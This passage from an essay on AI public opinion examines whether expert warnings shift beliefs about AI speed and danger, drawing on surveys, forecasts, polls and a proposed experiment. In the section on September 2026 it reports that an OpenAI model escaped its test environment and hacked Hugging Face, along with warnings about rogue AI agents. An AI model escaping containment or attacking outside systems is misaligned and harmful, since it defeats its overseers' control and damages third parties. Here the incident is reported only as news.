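Credibility alone doesn't explain the result. Suppose a listener moves toward the experts' date in proportion to how much she trusts the forecast. If she expected automation in 2050 and gives the 2026 forecast a weight of 0.05, she moves to late 2048. If she gives the more believable 2060 forecast a weight of 0.4, she moves to 2054, which should make her less worried. The 2060 date could frighten people only if many of them had expected automation even later or never. This is plausible because many people answer "never" when a survey allows it. Someone who had thought machines would never do her job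 and now thinks they might by 2060 may also suspect that some jobs will be automated much sooner.

Another possibility is that the 2060 date had no larger effect on worry than the other two. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.11 standard deviations. One date's effect can be just large enough to be statistically significant while another's is just too small, even if their true effects are the same. The true effect might be around 0.1 standard deviations for all three dates.

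The experiment weakens the hype critics' case but doesn't settle the question. If people barely change their expectations when experts give them a date, it seems unlikely that they would change them much when experts only sound frightened. A critic could reply that people doubt a forecast but may absorb the idea that AI is powerful from a warning about something else, without thinking about whether it's true. Menon and Zhang did not vary how credible the forecasters were, so they can't say how much of the resistance came from distrust. Their forecasts were also about job losses, which made them warnings of harm as well as messages about speed. And they ran the experiment in March 2024, when people had seen much less of what AI can do.

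### Whether the public expects AI sooner than experts do

The hype critics usually assume that the public already thinks AI is more advanced than it is. Survey results on this conflict. The American forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years came from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization. The survey's median respondent expected human-level AI and superintelligence in five years. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032, nine years away. On these figures, the public expected AGI much sooner than people who study the question.

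A year later, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, reported nearly the opposite from Sweden. They invited a random sample of adults, and 1,026 took part. Seventy-two percent said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only 13 percent expected this within ten years.

The latest comparison also suggests that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, also included members of the public. One question asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered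 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Survey | What people had to predict | The public | Experts or forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence", with no definition | In 2 years | 2032 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% said never | 2116, in a similar question to AI researchers |
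| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters |

These results may not conflict, because the questions differ so much. The Sentience Institute deliberately left its terms undefined to find out what people understood by them. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, though many researchers use the two terms for much the same thing. Many respondents probably took "general" to mean something like a chatbot that can talk about any subject, which they already had or could easily imagine having soon. Metaculus forecasters were predicting when AI would meet a detailed definition. Metaculus also had a question about a weaker form of AGI, with a much easier test, and its forecast for that was 2026, close to what the public expected.

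The Swedish question was much more demanding. "All types of jobs" includes plumbers, nurses and priests, so a respondent who could think of one job that a robot would never do well had a good reason to answer "never". Wording affects experts' answers in the same way. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their own question resembles the one about occupations, and that its wording may have made their respondents more skeptical.

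The LEAP survey also shows how much expert timelines depend on the question. The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks, but 2050 for AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The 2050 date is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists.

The 20-year gap makes sense given what the software question measures. The evaluation group METR works out how long a human expert takes on each of its test tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds a given share of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour result would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human comparison is a skilled newcomer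 to the project rather than someone who has worked on it for years. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically.

### Where the public and the experts part ways

The public's short-run forecasts of AI's software ability were close to the experts'. The median member of the public predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would be 3 hours long, compared with 3.4 hours for the median expert and 3.5 for the median superforecaster. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. But the public expected the next step, from 3 hours to 8, to take far longer. Their 2026 forecast implied one doubling in eight months, whereas if the next 1.4 doublings take until 2037, each takes about seven years.

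Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one, with a doubling about every three years after 2026. These calculations are rough, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people, but the public's answers fit exponential growth bias. Alternatively, people may have taken "eight hours" to mean a full working day, thought of a machine that replaces a programmer, and given a date for that.

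All three groups' forecasts soon looked cautious. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which already met the public's forecast for December. In METR's earlier results, the length of task AI could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026 rather than in 2028, 2030 or 2037. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress on the abilities involved in AI research was still fast and becoming harder to measure.

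This matters for the criticism that warnings mislead people about AI's abilities. A warning that made the public expect faster progress in software would have made their beliefs more accurate. It might still have misled them about other work if an alarming headline led them to conclude that AI would soon do everything well. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a useful new test for AI systems, and its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

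In another survey, the public and the experts hardly differed. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Everyone read the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated the probability of each. The median respondent in each group expected substantial progress, and the average economist gave a 61 percent chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Disagreement within the groups was much larger than the differences between them.

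Here again, the wording partly shaped the results. Even in the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Anyone who divided their probability among the three scenarios had therefore accepted something close to day-long software tasks by 2030, which the median member of the public in the LEAP survey did not expect until 2037. Half the jobs is a lower bar than the 80 percent success rate in the LEAP question, but that can hardly explain a seven-year gap. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized an earlier LEAP question for making people choose among three scenarios of this kind. Respondents who expect almost no progress have no option that fits their view. However, a detailed description gives all respondents the same thing to consider, which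 an undefined term like "AGI" does not.

The only evidence that the public overestimates the speed of AI progress comes from a question with undefined terms. When researchers describe a particular ability, people expect AI to reach it later than experts do, or at about the same time.

The Swedish survey also gives a reason not to treat beliefs about AI's speed and its danger as one belief. About 34 percent of respondents thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28 percent thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as humans. At least one in twenty therefore expected AI to escape human control without ever matching people at every job. Among those who gave dates, people who expected uncontrollable AI early also tended to expect better living standards early (a correlation of 0.53) and mass unemployment early (0.51). Perhaps people have a general sense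 of how fast AI is moving and apply it to both good and bad outcomes, though some may have just ticked the same box each time.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether alarm about danger, on its own, changes what people believe about speed. The experiment would be simple. Researchers would assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | No message about speed | "Experts say AI is advancing fast" |
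|---|---|---|
| **No message about danger** | Group A | Group B |
| **"Experts say AI is dangerous"** | Group C | Group D |

Everyone would then answer questions about both danger and speed. The 2023 statement is almost ideal as the danger message because nothing in it concerns speed. The speed message could report when experts expect AI to do work that takes a programmer a full day, without mentioning lost jobs. Menon and Zhang's texts would not work because they contained both messages, and Hou and colleagues' packet would not work either.

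The hype critics predict that group C will expect powerful AI sooner than group A does, even though group C was told nothing about speed. If warnings inform people about danger, group C should rate AI as more dangerous than group A does but give about the same dates. If people don't take in warnings of extinction, neither answer should change. Comparing B with A would also show whether news of fast progress frightens people by itself. If it does, some of the effect of any warning that mentions progress would come from that news.

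Group D matters because the two messages may work differently together than separately. Some people who rejected the 2023 statement told Moss and Sleegers that AI was not a threat yet. Such a person might be unmoved by the danger message or the speed message alone, but change her mind after hearing both. This would be a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one message depends on whether the person also got the other.

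The sample would have to be large. An effect of d = 0.1 is a reasonable target, since that is roughly what the 97 percent message did to beliefs about the causes of climate change. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Those two standards correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, so the true effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a comparison of two groups:

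people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

That makes about 3,140 people altogether, 785 in each of the four groups. To measure the overall effect of the danger message, researchers compare everyone in groups C and D with everyone in groups A and B. They can also use the same people to measure the overall effect of the speed message.

The interaction takes four times as many. It is the effect of the danger message among people who saw the speed message, minus its effect among people who did not:

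interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

Each of the four averages has some random error, with a variance of 1/n if the group has n people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1. In the interaction all four variances add up in full, which gives 4/n. In the overall effect of the danger message, each average counts for only half, so each variance shrinks to a quarter and the total is 1/n. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 therefore requires:

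people per group = 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 3,140

and about 12,560 people in all. If the interaction were only 0.05, the number would be about 50,000. An experiment with 3,140 people could answer the critics' main question but would probably miss an interaction unless it was at least twice as large as the effects of the messages.

Researchers could save money by asking the questions both before and after the messages. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample roughly in half, to about 1,600 for the overall effects and 6,400 for the interaction. However, people who have just given a date for human-level AI may stick to it to seem consistent.

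The speed questions should describe a particular ability, such as managing a patient's treatment as well as a doctor, and let people answer "never". Researchers can't average the answers if many people say "never", so they would have to compare the share who expect the ability by a certain year. If 40 percent of group A expected it by 2035, an effect of 0.1 would raise that to about 44 percent. It would also help to ask people what they think the experts believe, because a frightening statement might convince someone that experts expect rapid progress without changing how fast she expects progress to be.

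Crossed designs like this one are common. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment with 1,500 participants that combines three economics videos with two other variations. It tests whether understanding economics changes opinions about AI and redistribution, and does not separate danger from speed. With 1,500 people, comparing one half of the sample with the other would reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. An experiment that did separate danger from speed would need a larger sample, but this is feasible, since Battiston and colleagues questioned 11,418 people about job losses.

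## What open letters and public statements did to opinion

An experiment shows how people respond to reading one warning. Real warnings reach millions of people, many of whom see only a headline, and compete with other news. Polls are the obvious place to look for the effect of these warnings, because pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human extinction since the spring of 2023.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

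In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders soon signed it, but no major lab paused. The signers cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and described an "out-of-control race" between labs, so the letter was about the speed of AI development as well as its danger.

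The 22-word extinction statement followed on May 30. It asked for no particular action, which made it easier for company heads to sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people outside the field with little in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

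### September 2026

Less than a year later, some of those company heads asked for a slowdown themselves. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for an immediate slowdown in AI development. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face were already all over the news that week. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei worried a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

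Altman and Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, agreed the same day. Musk, whose data centers have Anthropic as a major customer, wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" but that progress would still be rapid.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals. Labs would give independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so they could watch safety work from the inside, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Labs in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves the hardest.

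ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and that some tech leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

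Amodei's essay contained much more about the speed of AI progress than the 2023 statement did. He named something AI might soon be able to do, said when, and called current progress "extremely fast". If people expected faster progress after reading the essay, they may simply have believed him, so September 2026 is a poor test of whether alarm alone makes AI seem more advanced.

### One question, asked since 2023

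The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| When YouGov asked | Respondents | Concerned | Nearest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Six months after the extinction statement |
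| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | A year and a half after the extinction statement |
| March 2025 | | 37% | Seven months before the superintelligence statement |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Four months before the superintelligence statement |

Public concern was no higher after the extinction statement than before it, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen by 10 points, far more than sampling error can explain. It then rose again before the October 2025 statement came out. This timing suggests that the letters were not the main influence on public concern.

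The first reading came after the pause letter, however, so the series can't show whether the letter had already raised concern. Pew's question about feelings toward AI in daily life does have an earlier reading, and concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. That period includes both 2023 warnings, but also GPT-4 and the months in which tens of millions of people first tried ChatGPT. Pew's figures are therefore equally consistent with warnings or chatbots having frightened people.

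The dip in 2024 and 2025 was probably real, since it also appears in another firm's polls. Gallup (2026) found that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. One possible reason is that people got used to chatbots by using them for everyday tasks, such as writing emails, without disaster.

The rise in early 2025 is harder to explain. YouGov (2025) reports a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll, so the margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 6. On its own, the increase from 37 to 43 percent is only just larger than that. But the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society also rose, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 in March, 41 in April and 47 in June.

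Fear of losing work does not seem to explain the rise. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 percent, and the share worried about their own job or hours stayed at about 35 percent. Nobody published an open letter as prominent as those of 2023, but *AI 2027*, a scenario written by forecasters, appeared in April. Such a scenario is also a form of expert worry, so the rise doesn't prove that warnings were irrelevant.

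How soon people expect powerful AI is harder to track over time. Our World in Data describes comparable long-run opinion data on AI as rare, and tracks only two recurring YouGov surveys, one on workers' fear of automation and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The second comes closest to showing a trend in beliefs about speed, but because it asks about "ever", it would miss a shift in people's expected date from 2060 to 2035. In March 2026, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Amodei's essay came out six months later, so many people had noticed the pace before it appeared.

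### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov had published these results by September 15, no more than three days after Amodei's essay, so most or all of the change must have come before the essay.

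Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so if everyone else had kept their 2023 views, the 19-point rise among liberals would have added about 5 points to the national figure. By this rough estimate, the figure would have reached around 50 percent, the highest in the series.

Comparing 2023 with 2026 also hides the changes in between. National concern fell by 10 points and then partly recovered, so conservatives may well have become less worried and then returned to where they started. Some people will also have changed their political label, which can move both groups' averages without anyone changing their mind about AI.

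Several other polls show a gap between the parties, but its size depends on the question:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are "very serious" (September 2026) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing "too fast" (published October 2026) | About three-quarters | About half |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (early 2026) | 46% | 37% |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (published July 2026) | 85% | 84% |

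The first row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the second from the AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The third is from another YouGov survey and the fourth from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), whose researchers describe AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. Responses to their question fit that description, but they counted anyone who thought AI even somewhat risky. That included nearly everybody, so the results can't show whether one side is much more alarmed than the other.

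Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed support for AI every day since April 2024. His *Support for AI Development* (2026) reports that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats around December 2024, a month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may be friendlier to a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. Consistent with this, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. People who think AI could escape human control have more to fear if they don't trust those who are supposed to control it. Jones also mentions that Musk's growing association with AI may have put Democrats off.

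None of these explanations involves an open letter. Conservatives could read the same warnings as liberals, and some conservatives signed the 2025 statement. If the warnings had worked mainly by informing people, both groups' views should have changed, though perhaps not equally. Either people chose whether to listen based on party loyalty, or political events changed liberals' views without much help from the warnings. Jones thinks AI may become politicized as climate science did. That would make later warnings less effective with the party that rejects them, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown gives Republicans a reason to reject Amodei's warnings.

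### The polls of autumn 2026

Polls about AI came out every few days after September 12. News reports often treated them as reactions to the warnings, but a poll published on September 16 may include answers from September 10. The table shows which polls could be reactions to the warnings.

| Poll | Interviews | Could some predate September 12? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Finished by about September 16 | Yes | About two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
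| CBS News | Finished by September 18 | Yes | Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people |
| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | No | AI's risks "very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Finished by September 30 | Unlikely | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | No | 46% viewed AI favorably, 45% unfavorably |
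| AP-NORC | Finished by October 8 | Unlikely | 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" |

The two-thirds figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the Politico poll. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives 63 percent for that poll. Landymore (2026) reported it under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A single poll can't show the change that "now" implies, and a person can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it.

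The rising percentages in these polls don't show that voters became more worried, because each question was easier to agree with than the last. In The Argument's poll of early June, 27 percent of voters thought extinction by AI was likely. In mid-September 63 percent saw a risk of it, and by the end of the month 73 percent were concerned. Without changing their mind, someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance would not call it likely, might call it a moderate risk, and could certainly be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival.

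The better evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after the warnings. In September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable views of AI had risen from 42 to 46 percent in a month, while unfavorable views had fallen from 51 to 45 percent. If Navigator questioned about 1,000 people each time, the rise in favorable views could be chance, but the fall in unfavorable ones probably wasn't.

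A month of warnings about rogue AI seems unlikely to have made people like AI more, though supporters of the marketing theory might expect it to, since they think warnings make AI look impressive. Simpler explanations are that Americans hear a mix of good and bad news about AI, as Navigator describes, and that the September respondents may have answered when anger about the Hugging Face incident was at its height.

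On the other hand, YouGov concluded from the Economist poll that concern about AI was rising quickly. General opinion of AI and fear of its dangers may have moved separately, since someone can learn that AI agents are more dangerous than she had thought and still be glad that AI helps her doctor.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, so most of the increase it reported must have happened before them.

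The September polls also suggest that people worry more about a different danger from the one Amodei described. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most people agreed with him about what to do, though. Forty-seven percent said American AI companies should slow down, and another 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted companies to slow AI development rather than stop it. Without an August poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how many people already held that view.

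### Why before-and-after polls can't settle the cause

It would be hard to isolate the effect of Amodei's essay on opinion even with perfect polls from September 11 and September 19, because Americans heard about the essay, Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident within days of one another. Candidates in the November midterms were also arguing about data centers at the time.

The incident is the most serious confounder, because it helped to produce the warning and could also have frightened people directly. Amodei cited it in his essay. In Engagious's focus groups, a description of the incident persuaded people whom a list of worried executives had not. Concern could therefore have risen after September 12 even if nobody had read the essay.

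Public concern can also affect when people issue warnings. Berkowitz describes a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that was already under way when Amodei published. Executives and campaigners are likely to speak when people are paying attention, so concern will tend to be rising around the time of a warning whether or not the warning adds to it.

Wording can produce differences larger than any change in the YouGov series. In April 2023, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the human race ending, with no cause given. Later in the same questionnaire, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction. Naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. If one pollster had asked the general question in May and another the nuclear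 one in June, a journalist could have reported a 23-point rise in concern.

YouGov checked whether question order affected answers about AI. In the first April poll, people read about the pause letter and its "profound risks" before answering the extinction question. In the second, they answered the extinction question first. The result was 46 percent in both polls, so reading a sentence about the letter probably had little immediate effect on the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the second poll also differed in other ways, such as listing eight other things that might end humanity.

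The second poll also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Among those who were asked without any mention of the letter, 57 percent supported a pause. Support was 61 percent among respondents who were told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing their fears, and 60 percent among those who also read the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error on these differences is nearly 8 points, so the letter's apparent 4-point effect may be due to chance. The question was about policy rather than danger, and many respondents had presumably already heard of the letter. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers randomly varied whether people read about an actual warning.

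Most polls are also too small to detect the effect one would expect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved ratings of catastrophe by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. If every American had read such headlines and reacted in the same way, a concern level of 40 percent would have risen to about 48. But if only one American in four notices a warning, the national figure rises by just 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, using the same standards as before, a pollster needs:

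people per poll = 2 × 7.85 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,400

YouGov's first poll was large enough to detect an effect of the size the experiments predict, but the later ones, with between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents, were not. A letter could therefore have had that full effect without visibly changing the poll results. The lack of a jump after May 2023 is evidence against a large effect on the whole public, but very weak evidence against a small one.

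### Asking every day

Jones's survey avoids one of these problems, the long gaps between polls. Every day since April 18, 2024, his software has recruited 11 new American adults through Prolific and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". It converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3, publishes the data and updates a web page, all automatically. By May 31, 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

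Their support fell from an average of 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, which is still slightly positive. Support rose by about 0.4 points a year until the spring of 2025, then fell by about 1 point a year. Jones estimates that the decline began on April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days.

Jones's estimate of the turning point is unusually precise for opinion research, but it can't identify a cause. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from about March 12 to May 25, 2025. *AI 2027* came out in that period, but President Trump also announced sweeping new tariffs and companies released a steady stream of new AI models. Support had already been falling for six months when the superintelligence statement appeared in October 2025. Jones fitted only one turning point, so his analysis doesn't show whether the trend changed again in October.

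Jones invites respondents to explain their answers, and the odds that they mention water or electricity have risen more than sixfold each year. At least part of the growing opposition therefore concerns data centers rather than extinction. Rozansky (2026), in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, reports the same trend in a separate survey.

Jones's published analysis stops at the end of May 2026, but he planned to keep the survey running until at least June 2027 and makes every answer public, so anyone could compare the 30 days before September 12 with the 30 days after. Support was already falling by about 0.08 points a month, so a drop of that size after the warnings would not be evidence that they had an effect. With 330 people in each window, the comparison would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Using 90-day windows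 would lower this threshold to about 0.13, but the later window would then include the midterm elections.

A larger survey would solve this cheaply. Jones pays each respondent 30 cents plus a 33 percent fee, so surveying 100 people a day would cost about $15,000 a year. Comparing responses from the 30 days before a warning with those from the 30 days after would let him detect a shift as small as 0.07 standard deviations. He would also need different questions, because support for AI development doesn't measure how dangerous people think AI is or how fast they think it is progressing. A respondent could become more afraid of AI and still want American companies to build it before Chinese ones do.

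### Asking the same people again

Each new poll questions different people, so some of the difference between two polls is due to chance. A panel avoids this by interviewing the same people more than once. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times.

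Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between the panel's two rounds, so the panel covers one prominent warning. Before the announcement, 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, and afterward 40 percent did. Among people interviewed twice, the share fell by 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. People did not report hearing more about AI than before. Over the same months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose by 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1, so the panel was evidently able to detect changes in opinion.

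This is mild evidence that the Mythos warning did not make the public as a whole more pessimistic about AI. But the question was about AI's impact in general, so someone who became more worried about hacking and more hopeful about medicine might have given the same answer both times.

Interviewing the same people again also made the estimates more precise. For expected impact, the margin of error was 4.8 points when Annenberg compared the two full samples and 3.7 when it compared each person's answers over time. Annenberg would have needed about 70 percent more people to get the same improvement from separate samples. A panel would also show whether liberals who were calm in 2023 are now worried, or whether different people now call themselves liberal.

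Annenberg's latest published round ended on July 19, so, like Jones's analysis, it stops before September 2026. The polls that cover the weeks after September 12 questioned new people each time. If Annenberg interviews its panel again, it can compare the new answers with those from before the warnings, but only on the questions it asked in the summer, none of which concerned extinction or human-level AI.

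A panel still can't separate the warnings from the other news of that month, because its members lived through all of it. Researchers could ask which events each person had heard about and then compare:

estimated effect = change among people who saw the warning − change among people who did not

If concern rose by 10 points among people who had heard of Amodei's essay and by 4 among those who had not, the essay's estimated effect would be 6 points. But people who had heard of the essay had probably also heard of the Hugging Face incident, and people who follow AI news may have been changing their minds faster anyway. Asking about each event separately would help if enough people had heard of only one.

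A randomized experiment could separate the effect of a warning from that of other news. When the next warning comes out, researchers could send the text to a random half of a survey panel, then ask all members how dangerous they think AI is and how fast they think it is progressing, once after a week and again after two months. Both halves would have seen the same news, so a difference between them would come from the warning. That difference would probably understate the warning's full effect, since some people in the other half would have read it on their own.

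## How disagreement and suspected motives change the response

Most experiments on AI warnings gave people only one side. In public, a warning usually meets a rebuttal, as when tech leaders split over Amodei's call for a slowdown, and both sides can have equal credentials. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is a well-known critic of fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such disagreement helps explain the mixed opinions about AI in surveys. It may, but surveys can't show that, because people also have mixed opinions on subjects where experts agree. Better evidence comes from experiments, most of them about climate change, vaccines and food.

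### Disagreement and other kinds of doubt

Scientists can express doubt in several ways, and people seem to mind some more than others. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in which researchers had added doubt to a message about science. They sorted the doubt into four kinds:

- a gap in knowledge, such as a study's limitations
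- a margin of error or a probability, such as a 65 percent chance
- a reminder that any scientific finding may change
- disagreement among experts or between studies

Disagreement had the most negative effect. It lowered people's belief in the message, its credibility or their willingness to follow its advice in 17 of the 48 publications, and no publication found that it raised them overall. Margins of error and probabilities never lowered these responses, and raised them in seven publications. Gustafson and Rice point out that only disagreement gives people evidence against the claim itself, because an expert who rejects it might be right.

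But they counted significant results without measuring effect sizes, and they warn that many of the samples were very small. Their own experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), tested all four kinds of doubt on 2,247 Americans, using climate change, the labeling of genetically modified food, and machinery hazards as topics. It found less harm, with disagreement doing damage only on climate change.

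Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and also found that disagreement had a small effect, worsening attitudes by d = 0.12 without changing how credible people found the message. A consensus message typically raises belief by about the same amount, so news of disagreement could roughly cancel its effect.

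Guo and colleagues' other main result contradicts the 2020 review, because numerical uncertainty worsened attitudes slightly more (0.15) than disagreement did. So it is fairly safe to say that disagreement makes a message a little less persuasive, but not that it does more harm than other kinds of doubt. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent may weaken the message as much as two experts who contradict each other.

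### One expert from each side

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute, which critics call false balance when nearly all the experts are on one side. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether telling readers how many experts hold each view is enough to fix the problem.

Koehler's first three experiments, with about 740 Americans, used film reviews. Everyone saw how many critics had liked a film, disliked it or had mixed feelings, and then estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read a line from the kindest review and a line from the harshest. Despite having the full counts, those people distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films (d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three experiments). The third experiment also asked how much the critics had agreed. People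 who had read the two lines gave answers about 1.1 standard deviations lower than people who had seen only the counts.

The fourth experiment used real votes by a panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of these statements and the votes on it:

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
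| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
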